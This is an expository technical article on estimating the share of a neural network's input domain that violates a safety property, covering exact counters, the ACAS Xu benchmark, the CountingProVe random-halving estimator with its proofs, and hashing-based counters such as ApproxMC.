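# Counting a neural network's unsafe inputs by combining random sampling with verification

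## Counting the inputs on which a network fails

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove what a trained network will or will not do on every input in some range, including inputs no one has tested. The standard problem is to determine whether any input in the range leads to a forbidden output. The counting version is to determine what share of the range does.

A yes-or-no check for unsafe inputs cannot rank two controllers for the same aircraft that both fail somewhere, even if one fails on a tiny fraction of its inputs and the other on half of them. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) defined the general counting problem for neural networks in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*. They intended the count to help people choose between models, train networks to have fewer unsafe inputs, and estimate how often a system will act unsafely. Exact counts are feasible only for small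 networks. For larger ones, researchers combine random sampling with verification to get a count or a range that is correct with a stated probability.

### Properties, violations and verifiers

A safety property consists of a set of allowed inputs, called the domain, and a condition that the network's output should meet on all of them. A violation is an input in the domain whose output breaks the condition.

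The running example of Marzari and colleagues is a network small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron forms a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. With the weights printed in the paper, the whole network is

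output = −ReLU(5x₁ − x₂) + 3·ReLU(3x₂ − x₁).

The domain is the unit square, so both inputs run from 0 to 1, and an input is safe if the output is at least 0. At the input (1, 0) the two weighted sums are 5 and −1. The ReLUs turn these into 5 and 0, and the output is −5, so (1, 0) is a violation. At (1, 1) the sums are 4 and 2 and the output is −4 + 6 = 2, so that input is safe.

The violation rate is the fraction of the domain made up of violations, and the safe rate is the remaining fraction. The algorithms are the same whether one counts points on a grid or measures continuous volume, and in both cases the rates weight every part of the domain equally. A violation rate of 2% therefore means that the network has a 2% chance of failing on an input drawn uniformly from the domain, which may differ from its chance of failing in actual use.

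Most of the counting methods rely on a complete verifier, a program that, given enough time, either proves that a region contains no violation or finds one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) described an early and influential example in *Reluplex*. A ReLU has only two modes, active (the value passes through) and inactive (the result is zero). Once the mode of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard linear programming can determine whether a violation exists. However, n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes. Reluplex reduces the number it must check by letting candidate solutions temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairing them step by step, and splitting into the active and inactive cases only when repeated repairs of the same ReLU have failed.

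### The exact counter

A verifier finds one violation and stops. Marzari and colleagues turned it into a counter by running it twice on each region, where a region is a box-shaped piece of the domain:

1. Does the region hold a violation? If the verifier proves that it does not, the whole region is safe and adds nothing to the count.
2. If it does, does the region also hold a safe point? This is the same query with the condition negated. If the verifier proves that there is no safe point, the whole region is unsafe and its full size goes into the count.
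3. If both answers are yes, the region is mixed. The counter cuts it into two equal halves and starts again on each.

The regions that need no further cutting are the leaves of a tree, and each is either wholly safe or wholly unsafe. The violation rate is the total size of the unsafe leaves divided by the size of the domain. On a grid, the cutting ends at the latest when each region is a single point. With continuous inputs, boxes never fit a slanted border exactly, so an implementation needs a minimum size at which to stop. The method works with any complete verifier. An incomplete one sometimes fails to prove a true statement, and Marzari and colleagues warn that the final count may then be too high.

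In the example network, the formula above gives a negative output exactly where x₂ is less than 0.8·x₁, so the violations fill a triangle in the lower right of the square. The counter can't use this inequality and relies only on the verifier's answers. The full square is mixed because it contains a violation at (1, 0) and a safe point at (1, 1). Cutting it at x₁ = 0.5 leaves two mixed halves, and cutting each half at x₂ = 0.5 gives four quarters. The upper left quarter is a safe leaf, since x₁ is at most 0.5 there and a violation would need x₂ below 0.4, but x₂ is at least 0.5. The lower right quarter is still mixed, but cutting it at x₁ = 0.75 separates off a piece in which every point is a violation, which adds an eighth of the square to the count. After that, most further cuts are near the line x₂ = 0.8·x₁, where regions stay mixed until they are very small.

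On a grid with step 0.01, which has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, Marzari and colleagues report 8,951 violations, a rate of 87.7%. The printed weights do not reproduce that figure. The triangle x₂ < 0.8·x₁ contains 4,080 of the grid points, or 40%, and the corner (1, 1) alone shows that a sizeable area is safe. Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, prints the same weights and count. Presumably the count came from a network with other weights. The error does not affect the algorithm, but 87.7% is best read as an example of the counter's output, not as a fact about this network.

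### Why exact counting does not scale

Katz and colleagues proved that finding even one violation is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Counting violations is harder still. The relevant class, #P (read "sharp P"), consists of the problems of counting such solutions. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in #P. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any #P-hard problem, and few computer scientists expect one.

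Marzari and colleagues proved the result by a reduction from counting satisfying assignments. Any logical formula built from three-term clauses translates into a ReLU network with inputs of 0 and 1 whose violations match, one for one, the assignments that make the formula true, so a method for counting the violations would also count those assignments. They called the problem #P-complete, which means that it is #P-hard and also belongs to #P. Marzari later stated only that it is #P-hard, a more cautious claim that is still enough to justify approximating the count.

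A hardness theorem concerns the worst case, and verifiers often do much better on networks that people actually train. But the exact counter was slow even on networks that are tiny by modern standards. Marzari and colleagues ran it on randomly generated networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs each. With two inputs, it took between 196 and 234 minutes and returned rates of 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05% for three networks. With five inputs, and also with ten, it had no answer after 24 hours, when they stopped it.

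The geometry of the tree explains much of this. Every mixed region requires two verifier calls and produces two more regions, and mixed regions cluster along the border between safe and unsafe inputs. On a two-dimensional grid of step 0.01, a straight border passes through about a hundred cells. In five dimensions, the border is a four-dimensional surface that passes through about 100⁴ cells, or a hundred million. Settling large blocks away from the border takes few verifier calls, but it does not reduce the number of cells on the border. Later exact counters can handle larger problems by using better bounds and parallel hardware.

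### ACAS Xu

The standard test bed for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers considered replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues verified an early prototype of those networks, and the benchmark has stayed in use since. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in all. The five inputs are the distance, direction and heading of another aircraft, the intruder, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" (carry on) and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

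There are 45 networks because the choice of network depends on two further quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The two numbers in a network's label correspond to these quantities, so network 2_1 is for a previous advisory of "weak left" and a time of zero seconds.

Two of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote down matter for counting.

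Property φ2 applies when the intruder is far away (at least 55,947.691 feet) and much slower (at most 60 feet per second, against at least 1,145 for the system's own aircraft). "Clear of conflict" should then never have the highest score, which marks the worst option. The property applies to 36 of the networks. Reluplex found a violation on 35 of them, while Marzari and colleagues put the number at 34. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so a network that has just advised a turn may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. A violation therefore breaches the property as written but is not necessarily dangerous.

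Property φ3 requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead and coming towards the aircraft at speed. Katz and colleagues proved the property on all 42 networks they tested. The 2023 counting paper reports that it holds on all 45, but Marzari reports 42 safe and 3 unsafe from a newer verifier. The true violation rate on the 42 safe networks is exactly zero, which makes φ3 a useful check on any method that estimates rates. φ2 is useful for testing the other difficult case, where rates are above zero but small.

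A single yes-or-no query on these networks no longer takes long. Reluplex took an average of about 39 minutes per network to find its violations of φ2. In tests by Marzari and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, a more recent verifier, found a violation in about 8 seconds on each of three networks and took 74 and 85 seconds to prove that two others had none. The exact counter still reached its 24-hour limit without finishing on φ2 for every network they tried.

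### Error and confidence

An estimate of the violation rate can be too high or too low, and the guarantee attached to it can be false. A separate quantity describes each of these problems.

The failure probability, δ, is the chance that the stated guarantee is false, and the confidence is 1 − δ. This chance comes from the algorithm's own random choices. The violation rate is fixed for a given network and property, but the algorithm's output varies from run to run. If δ is 0.01, we should expect at most about ten of a thousand independent runs on the same network to return a false bound.

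The size of the error can be additive or multiplicative. An additive error is a distance in percentage points, so an estimate of 5% with an additive error of up to 2 points means a true rate between 3% and 7%. A multiplicative error is a proportion of the true value, as in "within a factor of two". For middling rates the choice hardly matters. For small ones it matters a great deal, as two results from CountingProVe, the randomised estimator that Marzari and colleagues proposed alongside the exact counter, make plain. Both have a stated confidence of at least 99%:

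| Network | Interval for the violation rate | Width | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, two inputs (true rate 55.22%) | 54.13% to 57.5% | 3.37 points | 1.06 |
| ACAS Xu network 2_1, property φ2 | 0.45% to 5.01% | 4.56 points | 11.1 |

The two intervals are similarly precise in percentage points, but the first is much more precise relative to the rate being estimated. It gives the rate to within about 6%, while the second is so wide that the network could fail on anywhere from one input in 220 to one in 20.

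The guarantees repeatedly use Markov's inequality. If a random quantity is never negative, the chance that it reaches k times its average or more is at most 1/k. For example, if a randomised algorithm's estimates average 2% over many runs, the chance that a particular run returns 10% or more is at most one in five. If more than a fifth of the runs returned at least 10%, they would pull the average above 2% even if all the others returned zero.

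Markov's inequality holds however the estimates are distributed, so it suits an algorithm that splits a network's domain in unpredictable ways. It limits how often the estimates are far too high, but not how often they are too low. For example, if the true rate were 2%, an algorithm that returned 100% in one run out of fifty and 0% in the rest would have the correct average and satisfy the inequality, even though 49 of its 50 answers would be far too low.

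## CountingProVe: halve the domain at random, count one piece, scale up

CountingProVe cuts the domain in two, keeps either side with equal probability, and repeats until the remaining region is small enough for the exact counter to finish. It then doubles the count once for every cut. A single estimate may be far off, but the estimates are correct on average, and Markov's inequality limits how often they are too high. Marzari and colleagues adapted the idea from a method for counting the solutions of logical formulas.

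### SampleCount

The models of a Boolean (true-or-false) formula are the assignments that make it true. *From Sampling to Model Counting* (Gomes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2007) proposed SampleCount, a randomised algorithm that computes a lower bound on the number of models, which holds with a chosen confidence.

Gomes and colleagues started from an older strategy. Suppose a program can draw a formula's models uniformly at random. If two thirds of the drawn models set the variable x₁ to true, one can fix x₁ to true, count the models of the simpler formula that remains, and multiply by 3/2. Repeating this with other variables shrinks the formula until an exact counter can handle it. However, drawing models uniformly is very hard, and a program that draws them unevenly gets the multipliers wrong. ApproxCount, an earlier program that used this strategy, came with no guarantee. When they tested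 it, its answer was too low by a factor of about 10³⁹⁸ on one formula and too high by a factor of about 10⁷ on another.

SampleCount uses the samples only to choose which variable to fix next, picking the one that is closest to evenly split between true and false in the sampled models. It then sets that variable by a fair coin flip and always multiplies the remaining count by 2. If x₁ is true in 2M/3 of the M models and false in the other M/3, the estimate is either 4M/3 or 2M/3, which average to M. The average is M even if the sampler works badly, because the samples no longer affect the coin flip or the multiplier.

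Choosing variables badly can still make the estimates vary wildly, because the procedure fixes one unbalanced variable after another. Gomes and colleagues ran the procedure 1,800 times on a formula with 16.9 million models, choosing the variables at random. The running average stayed low for hundreds of runs. Then one run returned 2.1 billion and a later one returned 4.3 billion, each more than 100 times the true count. When they used just 20 samples to guide each choice, the running average approached the true count much sooner.

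SampleCount turns such estimates into a lower bound by reducing each one by a small slack factor and reporting the smallest of several runs. On a test formula from circuit design with nearly 9,000 variables, SampleCount fixed about 3,000 of them in half an hour, and an exact counter finished the rest in under two minutes. The result was a lower bound of 5.9 × 10¹³³⁹ models at 99% confidence. Exact counters working on the whole formula had found no models after 12 hours.

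### The algorithm

In CountingProVe, violations take the place of models, and cutting a box in two takes the place of fixing a variable. The user chooses the number of repetitions t, the tolerance factor β, and the number m of violations to sample before each cut. Each run then goes as follows:

1. Start with the whole domain and set the number of cuts, s, to zero.
2. Try the exact counter on the current region, with a time limit of a fraction of a second. If it finishes, go to step 6.
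3. Draw random points in the region, uniformly, to collect up to m violations.
4. Take the next input in rotation, find the median of its values among the sampled violations, and cut the region there. For example, if the input runs from 0 to 1 and the median is 0.33, one piece runs from 0 to 0.33 and the other from 0.33 to 1.
5. Toss a fair coin to decide which piece to keep, and discard the other. Record the kept fraction, which is the size of the kept piece divided by the size of the region before the cut. Add one to s and return to step 2.
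6. The region that remains is the leaf. Compute the run's estimate from the exact violation rate of the leaf:

estimate = 2^(s − β) × (violation rate of the leaf) × α₁ × α₂ × … × αₛ

Here α₁ to αₛ are the kept fractions. After t runs, CountingProVe returns the smallest estimate as its lower bound on the violation rate.

The exact counter gives the rate within the leaf, and multiplying by the kept fractions converts this rate into a share of the whole domain. The factor 2^s compensates for the pieces discarded by coin flips. The factor 2^(−β) lowers the estimate, by 1.4% when β is 0.02, to make overestimates less likely.

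If the sampling finds fewer than m violations, the algorithm uses the ones it has, or cuts at random. Marzari and colleagues also saved time in their experiments by making a fixed number of cuts before the first call to the exact counter, since early calls nearly always run out of time. They used 17 cuts for a network with two inputs and 45 for larger ones. The printed pseudocode is missing a line to restore the full domain between runs. Without it, the second run would begin inside the first run's leaf. The pseudocode for SampleCount includes this reset.

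A network's violations are easier to divide evenly than a formula's models. SampleCount must choose among the formula's variables, and perhaps none of them divides the models evenly. Gomes and colleagues partly solved this problem by also letting the algorithm force two variables to be equal or opposite. A numerical input can be cut at almost any value, so CountingProVe can nearly always divide the sampled violations in half.

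### A worked example

Suppose a domain has 1,000 points and 400 of them are violations, so the true rate is 40%. CountingProVe cuts the domain once, into a piece of 600 points with 210 violations and a piece of 400 points with 190. The exact counter can count the violations in either piece.

| Piece kept | Violation rate of the piece | Kept fraction | Estimate without β | Estimate with β = 0.02 |
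|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 points, 210 violations | 35% | 0.6 | 42% | 41.4% |
| 400 points, 190 violations | 47.5% | 0.4 | 38% | 37.5% |

The sizes of the pieces cancel out. Multiplying 35% by 0.6 gives 21%, which is 210 violations out of 1,000 points, and doubling that gives 42%. Only how the cut divides the violations matters, so the algorithm cuts at the median of the violations rather than at the middle of the box.

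A run that keeps the larger piece overestimates the rate, even after the reduction for β. But CountingProVe reports the smallest estimate, so with 350 runs using this same cut, the answer is too high only if all 350 coin flips select the larger piece. In practice the answer will be 37.5%, a correct lower bound that is quite close to the true rate.

Now suppose the cut puts all 400 violations on one side. Without β, a run returns 80% or 0%, and the average is still 40%. After 350 runs, the smallest estimate is almost certain to be 0%. The bound is again correct, but it is uninformative because every network has a violation rate of at least 0%.

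Smaller imbalances also compound over many cuts. Suppose each of 17 cuts split the violations in the ratio 210 to 190. Each cut would then multiply the estimate by 1.05 or 0.95. Among 350 runs, at least one would probably keep the lighter piece in 14 or more of its 17 cuts, and its estimate would be at most 56% of the true rate. With β = 0.02, a true rate of 40% would give a lower bound of about 22%. This explains why Marzari and colleagues used so many samples, setting m to 1.5 million for the random networks and 3 million for ACAS Xu.

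### Why the lower bound is correct

The proof tracks the number of surviving violations, doubled once for every cut. Let V be the number of violations in the domain and Vᵢ the number left after i cuts, so that the tracked quantity is 2^i × Vᵢ. The next cut divides the Vᵢ violations into a on one side and Vᵢ − a on the other, and the coin keeps each side with probability ½. The expected value after the cut is therefore

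½ × 2^(i+1) × a + ½ × 2^(i+1) × (Vᵢ − a) = 2^i × Vᵢ.

The number a has dropped out, so the expected value after the cut equals the value before it, wherever the cut was. This property makes the quantity a martingale. Its average never changes, so 2^s × Vₛ still has average V at the end of a run. This remains true when the stopping point depends on what has happened so far, as it does in CountingProVe, provided that the decision to stop doesn't depend on future coin tosses and the number of cuts has an upper limit.

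Dividing the scaled-up count by the number of points in the domain and multiplying by 2^(−β) gives the estimate. If the true violation rate is p, the average estimate is 2^(−β) × p. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a single run returns more than p is at most 2^(−β). The smallest of t estimates is above p only if all t are, and the runs are independent, so the failure probability δ is at most 2^(−βt). If p is zero, every estimate is zero and the bound can't fail.

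Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, so βt is 7 and δ is at most 1/128, or 0.78%. This gives a confidence of at least 99.2%. Almost all of it comes from repetition, since the inequality allows a single run to overestimate with a probability of up to 98.6%. Gomes and colleagues also used βt = 7 for SampleCount.

A single run can fail almost as often as that allowance permits. For example, suppose a domain with 63 violations is cut at the median six times, and that 63 of the 64 possible leaves hold one violation each. A run that ends in one of those 63 leaves estimates 64 × 2^(−0.02), or 63.1 violations. The probability that a run overestimates is therefore 63/64, or 98.4%. The error is tiny, but it counts as a failure of the bound, so no general proof could give a much stronger guarantee for a single run than Markov's inequality does.

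The published proofs argue differently and have a gap. Gomes and colleagues first fix the number of cuts, s, while Marzari and colleagues first fix the sequence of cuts. Both then assume that each violation survives with probability 2^(−s). Fixing the whole sequence, including the sides kept, determines which violations survive, so nothing random is left. Fixing only the number of cuts works if the user sets s in advance, but the assumption can fail if s depends on the coin. Suppose the first cut divides 400 violations into 100 and 300, the exact counter can handle the piece with 100 at once, and the other piece needs one more cut, into 150 and 150. Without β, runs with one cut always give 200 and runs with two cuts always give 600. Neither group averages 400, but the two are equally likely, so the overall average does. The theorem is still true, and the martingale argument proves it without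 the faulty step.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem for CountingProVe limits only overestimates, so an algorithm that always returned 0% would satisfy it. A concentration bound, such as the one behind an opinion poll's margin of error, is much stronger. It limits how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth in either direction, and the limit tightens as the sample grows.

This weakness also makes the method robust. The proof requires no assumptions about the shape of the unsafe area, the number of samples or the quality of the cuts. A biased sampler or a poor splitting rule can push the lower bound towards zero, but it can't raise the failure probability above 2^(−βt), as long as the coin is fair and independent of the cut. Marzari and colleagues stress this point, which is the strongest argument for their method because nobody knows in advance where a network's violations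 lie.

Extra runs increase the confidence but do not bring the bound closer to the true count, because adding estimates can only lower the smallest one or leave it unchanged. Gomes and colleagues noticed this and suggested putting the runs into groups, averaging the estimates within each group, and reporting the smallest average. The group averages have the same expected value as single estimates, so the same proof applies. They also vary less, so the smallest of them tends to be higher. The published version of CountingProVe doesn't group its runs, though the change would be easy to make.

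CountingProVe can also be fast, even though the problem is #P-hard, because it doesn't promise a result close to the true count. Marzari and colleagues argue that it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size N, because a number of cuts proportional to log N reduces the leaf to a constant size. But they calculate the number of cuts by taking N from the number of grid points, and testing every grid point one by one also takes time proportional to N. It is more useful to compare how the cuts and grid points grow with the number of inputs. Since log N is proportional to the number of inputs, doubling the inputs doubles the number of cuts but squares the number of grid points.

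### The upper bound and the confidence of the interval

To get an upper bound on the violation rate, CountingProVe runs on the negated property, so that safe points count as violations. This gives a lower bound on the safe rate, which is then subtracted from 100%. For the random network with a true violation rate of 55.22%, the upper bound of 57.5% comes from a lower bound of 42.5% on the safe rate, whose true value is 44.78%. The upper bound fails exactly when the bound on the safe rate is too high, so it has the same failure probability of at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02, the two reductions alone make the interval about 1.4 percentage points wide, even if every cut is perfect.

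The separate guarantees for the two ends guarantee only 98.4% confidence that both are correct, less than the 1 − 2^(−βt), or 99.2%, that Marzari and colleagues claim. Each end can fail with a probability of up to 1/128, and the two failures may occur in different runs of the whole procedure. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is 2/128, or 1.6%. Using independent coin tosses for the two ends makes almost no difference, since 127/128 squared is also 98.4%.

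Raising t from 350 to 383 for each end would fix this by bringing the joint failure probability below 1%, with about 9% more runs. These corrected figures come from simple arithmetic on β and t. They do not appear in the original paper or in Marzari's 2026 thesis, which repeats the lemma on the joint interval unchanged.

Where Marzari and colleagues state a confidence of at least 99% for an interval, their theorems support only 98.4%. The correction matters little for reading the published results, because the intervals may well be correct more often than the proof guarantees.

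### Results on random networks

Marzari and colleagues ran CountingProVe on the same seven random networks as the exact counter, with each input ranging from 0 to 1.

| Inputs | Exact violation rate | Exact counter | CountingProVe interval | CountingProVe time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min |
| 2 | 55.22% | 196 min | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 min |
| 2 | 68.05% | 210 min | 66.21% to 69.1% | 45 min |
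| 5 | unknown | stopped after 24 h | 8.42% to 13.2% | 122 min |
| 5 | unknown | stopped after 24 h | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 min |
| 5 | unknown | stopped after 24 h | 91.73% to 96.23% | 121 min |
| 10 | unknown | stopped after 24 h | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min |

The exact rate is known for three of the intervals, and all three contain it. Their lower bounds are 95% to 98% of the true rate, much tighter than the theorem requires. SampleCount's lower bounds were often much further off. For one family of formulas, its lower bound was 1.2 × 10³⁰ models when the true count was 5.4 × 10³³, about 4,500 times higher. Median cuts probably explain much of the difference between the two methods, although SampleCount's formulas also had far more variables to fix.

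No exact rate is available for the other four networks, but the number at the end of each network's label may indicate roughly what it is. For the two-input networks, these numbers are 20, 56 and 68, close to the exact rates in percent. For the other four, they are 9, 50, 95 and 76, and each lies inside the corresponding interval. The numbers are presumably rough estimates made beforehand, perhaps by plain sampling, but Marzari and colleagues describe the labels only as identifiers.

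The running times grow slowly with the number of inputs, from about 40 minutes for two inputs to 2 hours for five and 5 hours for ten, roughly as one would expect if the time depends mainly on the number of cuts. On two inputs, CountingProVe was about five times faster than the exact counter. The exact counter used BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, while CountingProVe used ProVe, which runs in parallel on a graphics card. This difference explains only a small part of the gap, because in a separate test on the network with a rate of 55.22%, CountingProVe took 60 minutes with BaB and 50 with ProVe. The t runs are also independent of each other, so a computer could do them in parallel. Marzari and colleagues mention this speed-up but did not use it.

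### How much the verifier contributes

CountingProVe combines sampling with verification, but on small networks nearly all of its precision comes from the sampling. Wherever a region is cut, choosing a side by a fair coin flip keeps half of the region on average, so after 17 cuts the average leaf is 1/131,072 of the domain. Marzari and colleagues used a grid with a step of 0.001. With two inputs, this grid has 1,001 × 1,001, or about a million, points, so the average leaf holds about eight. The violations among eight points can be counted immediately by running the network on each one, without a verifier.

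After 45 cuts, the average leaf on such a grid holds about 29 points with five inputs, few enough to test one by one, and about 3 × 10¹⁶ points with ten inputs. A verifier can prove in a single query that a leaf of that larger size is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, which testing points can't do. If the exact counter runs out of time, though, the algorithm makes more cuts, and the leaves get smaller.

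The published intervals don't quite fit a grid of a million points. With 17 cuts, each violation in the leaf would add 12.9 percentage points to the estimate, so the possible estimates nearest the true rate of 55.22% would be 51.6% and 64.5%. The average leaf would hold 4.2 violations, so the smallest of 350 estimates would almost certainly be 51.6% or less, but the reported lower bound is 54.13%. The program presumably measured its regions by continuous volume, at least in part, or used a finer grid. The theorem also holds for volume, as long as the leaf's violation rate and the kept fractions are both shares of volume.

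A count for ACAS Xu contains a similar slip. Marzari and colleagues convert their lower bound of 2.35% for network 2_7 into at least 23,547 violations on a grid with three decimal digits. That is 2.35% of 1,001 × 1,001 points, a grid for two inputs, although the network has five. The slip doesn't affect the percentage, but with 1,001 points for each of the five inputs, the count would be about 2.4 × 10¹³ violations.

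The samples matter most in leaves that lie deep inside the unsafe area. For such a leaf, the exact counter returns a rate of 100%, and the estimate reduces to 2^(s − β) times the kept fractions. These fractions depend on the positions of the cuts, which are set by the medians of sampled violations. The verifier only confirms that the leaf contains no safe point.

The proof also does not require an exact count of the leaf. It uses only the average of the estimates, so any non-negative estimate of the leaf's rate with the correct average would preserve the guarantee. One such estimate is the share of violations among a few random points in the leaf. It would vary more than an exact count and so lower the final bound, but the bound would be correct with the same confidence. Exact counting also adds the risk of errors in the verifier.

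Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers directly by running CountingProVe with BaB, with ProVe and, on one network, with NSVerify, using the same random seed each time.

| Network | β and t | Cuts | Interval with every verifier | BaB | NSVerify | ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, true rate 55.22% | 0.1 and 70 | 15 | 51.36% to 59.17% | 10 min | not run | 8 min |
| 2 inputs, true rate 55.22% | 0.02 and 350 | 22 | 53.77% to 57.03% | 60 min | not run | 50 min |
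| 5 inputs, true rate unknown | 0.02 and 350 | 79 | 92.42% to 96.22% | 185 min | 180 min | 150 min |

The intervals are identical to the last printed digit, as expected. The same seed produces the same samples, cuts and coin tosses, and therefore the same leaves, on which all correct verifiers must agree. The test shows that the verifiers are interchangeable and that each handled the leaves without difficulty, even though BaB had failed to count the whole domain of the same five-input network in 24 hours. It adds no independent evidence that the intervals contain the true rates.

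The number of cuts in the last two rows again suggests very small leaves. With a step of 0.001, a two-input grid has about 2²⁰ points and a five-input grid about 2⁵⁰, so the average leaf would contain less than one grid point after 22 cuts in the first and 79 in the second. The network's output barely changes within regions that small, so almost any verifier can check them quickly. Switching from BaB to ProVe reduced the running time by at most a fifth, so most of the remaining time probably went into sampling.

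## Hashing counters: random cells and a two-sided guarantee

CountingProVe cuts the input space along its coordinates, so violations that lie close together tend to be kept or discarded together. A hashing counter instead uses a hash function to scatter the inputs over many cells without regard to their position, so each cell holds roughly the same number of violations. A solver lists the violations in one randomly chosen cell, and the counter multiplies that number by the number of cells. The counter repeats this several times and returns the median.

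Like SampleCount, the method comes from work on Boolean formulas. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) traces it to Valiant's work on formulas with a single solution (also called a model). The leading program of this kind is ApproxMC, first released in 2013. To count a network's violations, one writes the network and the broken condition as a single formula whose solutions are the violations.

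### Parity constraints

ApproxMC works on inputs written as strings of bits. To build a parity constraint, it tosses a fair coin for each bit to choose a random subset, then tosses once more to decide whether the number of ones in that subset must be odd or even. For example, a constraint might require x₁, x₃ and x₄ to contain an odd number of ones. A set of m such constraints divides the inputs into 2^m cells, and ApproxMC keeps the inputs in the cell that satisfies all m.

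Because of the final toss, any particular input satisfies a random constraint with probability ½. Any two different inputs satisfy it independently of each other, a property called pairwise independence. Since the two inputs differ in at least one bit, the random subset contains an odd number of their differing bits half of the time. Their parities differ in exactly those cases, so both inputs satisfy the constraint with probability ¼. This holds whether the inputs are close together or far apart.

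### The algorithm and its guarantee

The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, describe the algorithm, which relies on a SAT solver, a program that finds a solution to a Boolean formula or proves that it has none:

1. Compute a threshold, 9.84 × (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) × (1 + 1/ε)². For ε = 0.8 it is about 72.
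2. List solutions with the SAT solver, excluding each one after finding it. If they run out before the threshold, return the exact count.
3. Otherwise, draw random parity constraints and find the smallest number m of them that leaves fewer solutions than the threshold.
4. If c solutions remain, record the estimate 2^m × c.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new constraints, t times in all, and return the median estimate.

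If N is the true number of solutions, the guarantee is

Pr[ N/(1 + ε) ≤ answer ≤ (1 + ε) × N ] ≥ 1 − δ.

With the usual settings, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80%. Tan and colleagues give the example of a formula whose 180 solutions are the ways to assign each of two pigeons at least one of five holes, with no hole shared. ApproxMC returned 184 after nine runs, and any estimate from 100 to 324 would have been within the factor of 1.8.

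### One run: Chebyshev's inequality

Suppose a formula has 1,000 solutions and the counter adds 5 parity constraints. Each solution survives with probability 1/32, so the cell holds 31.25 solutions on average. Because the survival events are pairwise independent, their variances add up to 1,000 × 1/32 × 31/32, or about 30.3, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.5.

By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a random quantity lies at least d from its average is at most its variance divided by d². The estimate, 32 times the number of solutions in the cell, is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count if the cell holds between 18 and 56 solutions. Any other number is at least 14.25 from the average, and the chance of that is at most 30.3/14.25², or 15%.

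Lei, Takisaka and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* that the variance of a cell's solution count is never larger than its average. The relative error therefore shrinks as the average count grows. Halving the error takes about four times as many solutions per cell, which is why the threshold contains the factor (1 + 1/ε)².

The full proof is harder because ApproxMC chooses the number of constraints itself. With 1,000 solutions and a threshold of 72, it would usually stop at four constraints, where the cell holds 62.5 solutions on average. But it can stop too early if a cell that should be large happens to hold few solutions. Tan and colleagues bound the probabilities of four kinds of failure: stopping at least three constraints too early (1.6%), getting too low a count after stopping two constraints too early (4.8%), getting too low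 a count after stopping one constraint too early (9.2%), and getting a wrong count at the right number of constraints (20.3%). A single run therefore fails with a probability of at most 36%.

### Many runs: the median

The median of nine estimates can be outside the permitted range only if at least five of them are. If each run independently has a 36% chance of failing, the probability that five or more fail is 18.9%, just under the usual δ of 20%. Seven runs would not be enough, since the probability that four or more fail is 21.7%. The median's failure probability falls exponentially as the number of runs, t, increases, so high confidence requires relatively few extra runs.

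CountingProVe cannot use this argument. In the earlier example where all 400 violations were on one side of the cut, a parity constraint would keep 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, however tightly the violations cluster. Coordinate cuts don't limit the variance this way, so CountingProVe has to rely on Markov's inequality, which gives only a one-sided bound. Its individual runs can also fail too often for a median to help. In a hashing counter, extra runs make the median more reliable without systematically raising or lowering it.

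The guarantee is also multiplicative, so the bound on relative error is the same for a hundred violations as for a trillion. Below the threshold, the count is exact, and if there are no violations, the solver proves it. Random testing can't match this when violations are extremely rare, because it may never find one.

### What the hashing costs

In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) point out that no efficient randomised algorithm can do approximate counting with this accuracy in general unless NP = RP, which few computer scientists believe. ApproxMC makes a number of solver calls that grows only with the logarithm of the number of input bits, but a single call can take exponential time.

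Parity constraints make these calls harder. Most SAT solvers work with clauses, which are lists of conditions of which at least one must hold, and a parity constraint on k bits takes 2^(k−1) clauses unless extra variables are added. A random constraint involves half of the input bits on average, and Tan and colleagues report that translating the constraints often produced hundreds of thousands of clauses. ApproxMC therefore uses CryptoMiniSat, a solver that can also reason about parity constraints directly. Shorter constraints would help, but *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) notes that they weaken the bound on the error. Lei and colleagues found that the constant 9.84 served mainly to simplify the proof, and they made ApproxMC 1.65 to 2.46 times faster by choosing different parameters.

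A second drawback matters more for neural networks. Most network verifiers bound the output over a box, but the points in a cell are scattered across the domain. If a coordinate is written in binary, its last bit changes at every grid step, so a constraint that includes this bit separates many neighbouring points. The smallest box around a cell is typically almost the whole domain, so bounds over that box give little information about the cell.

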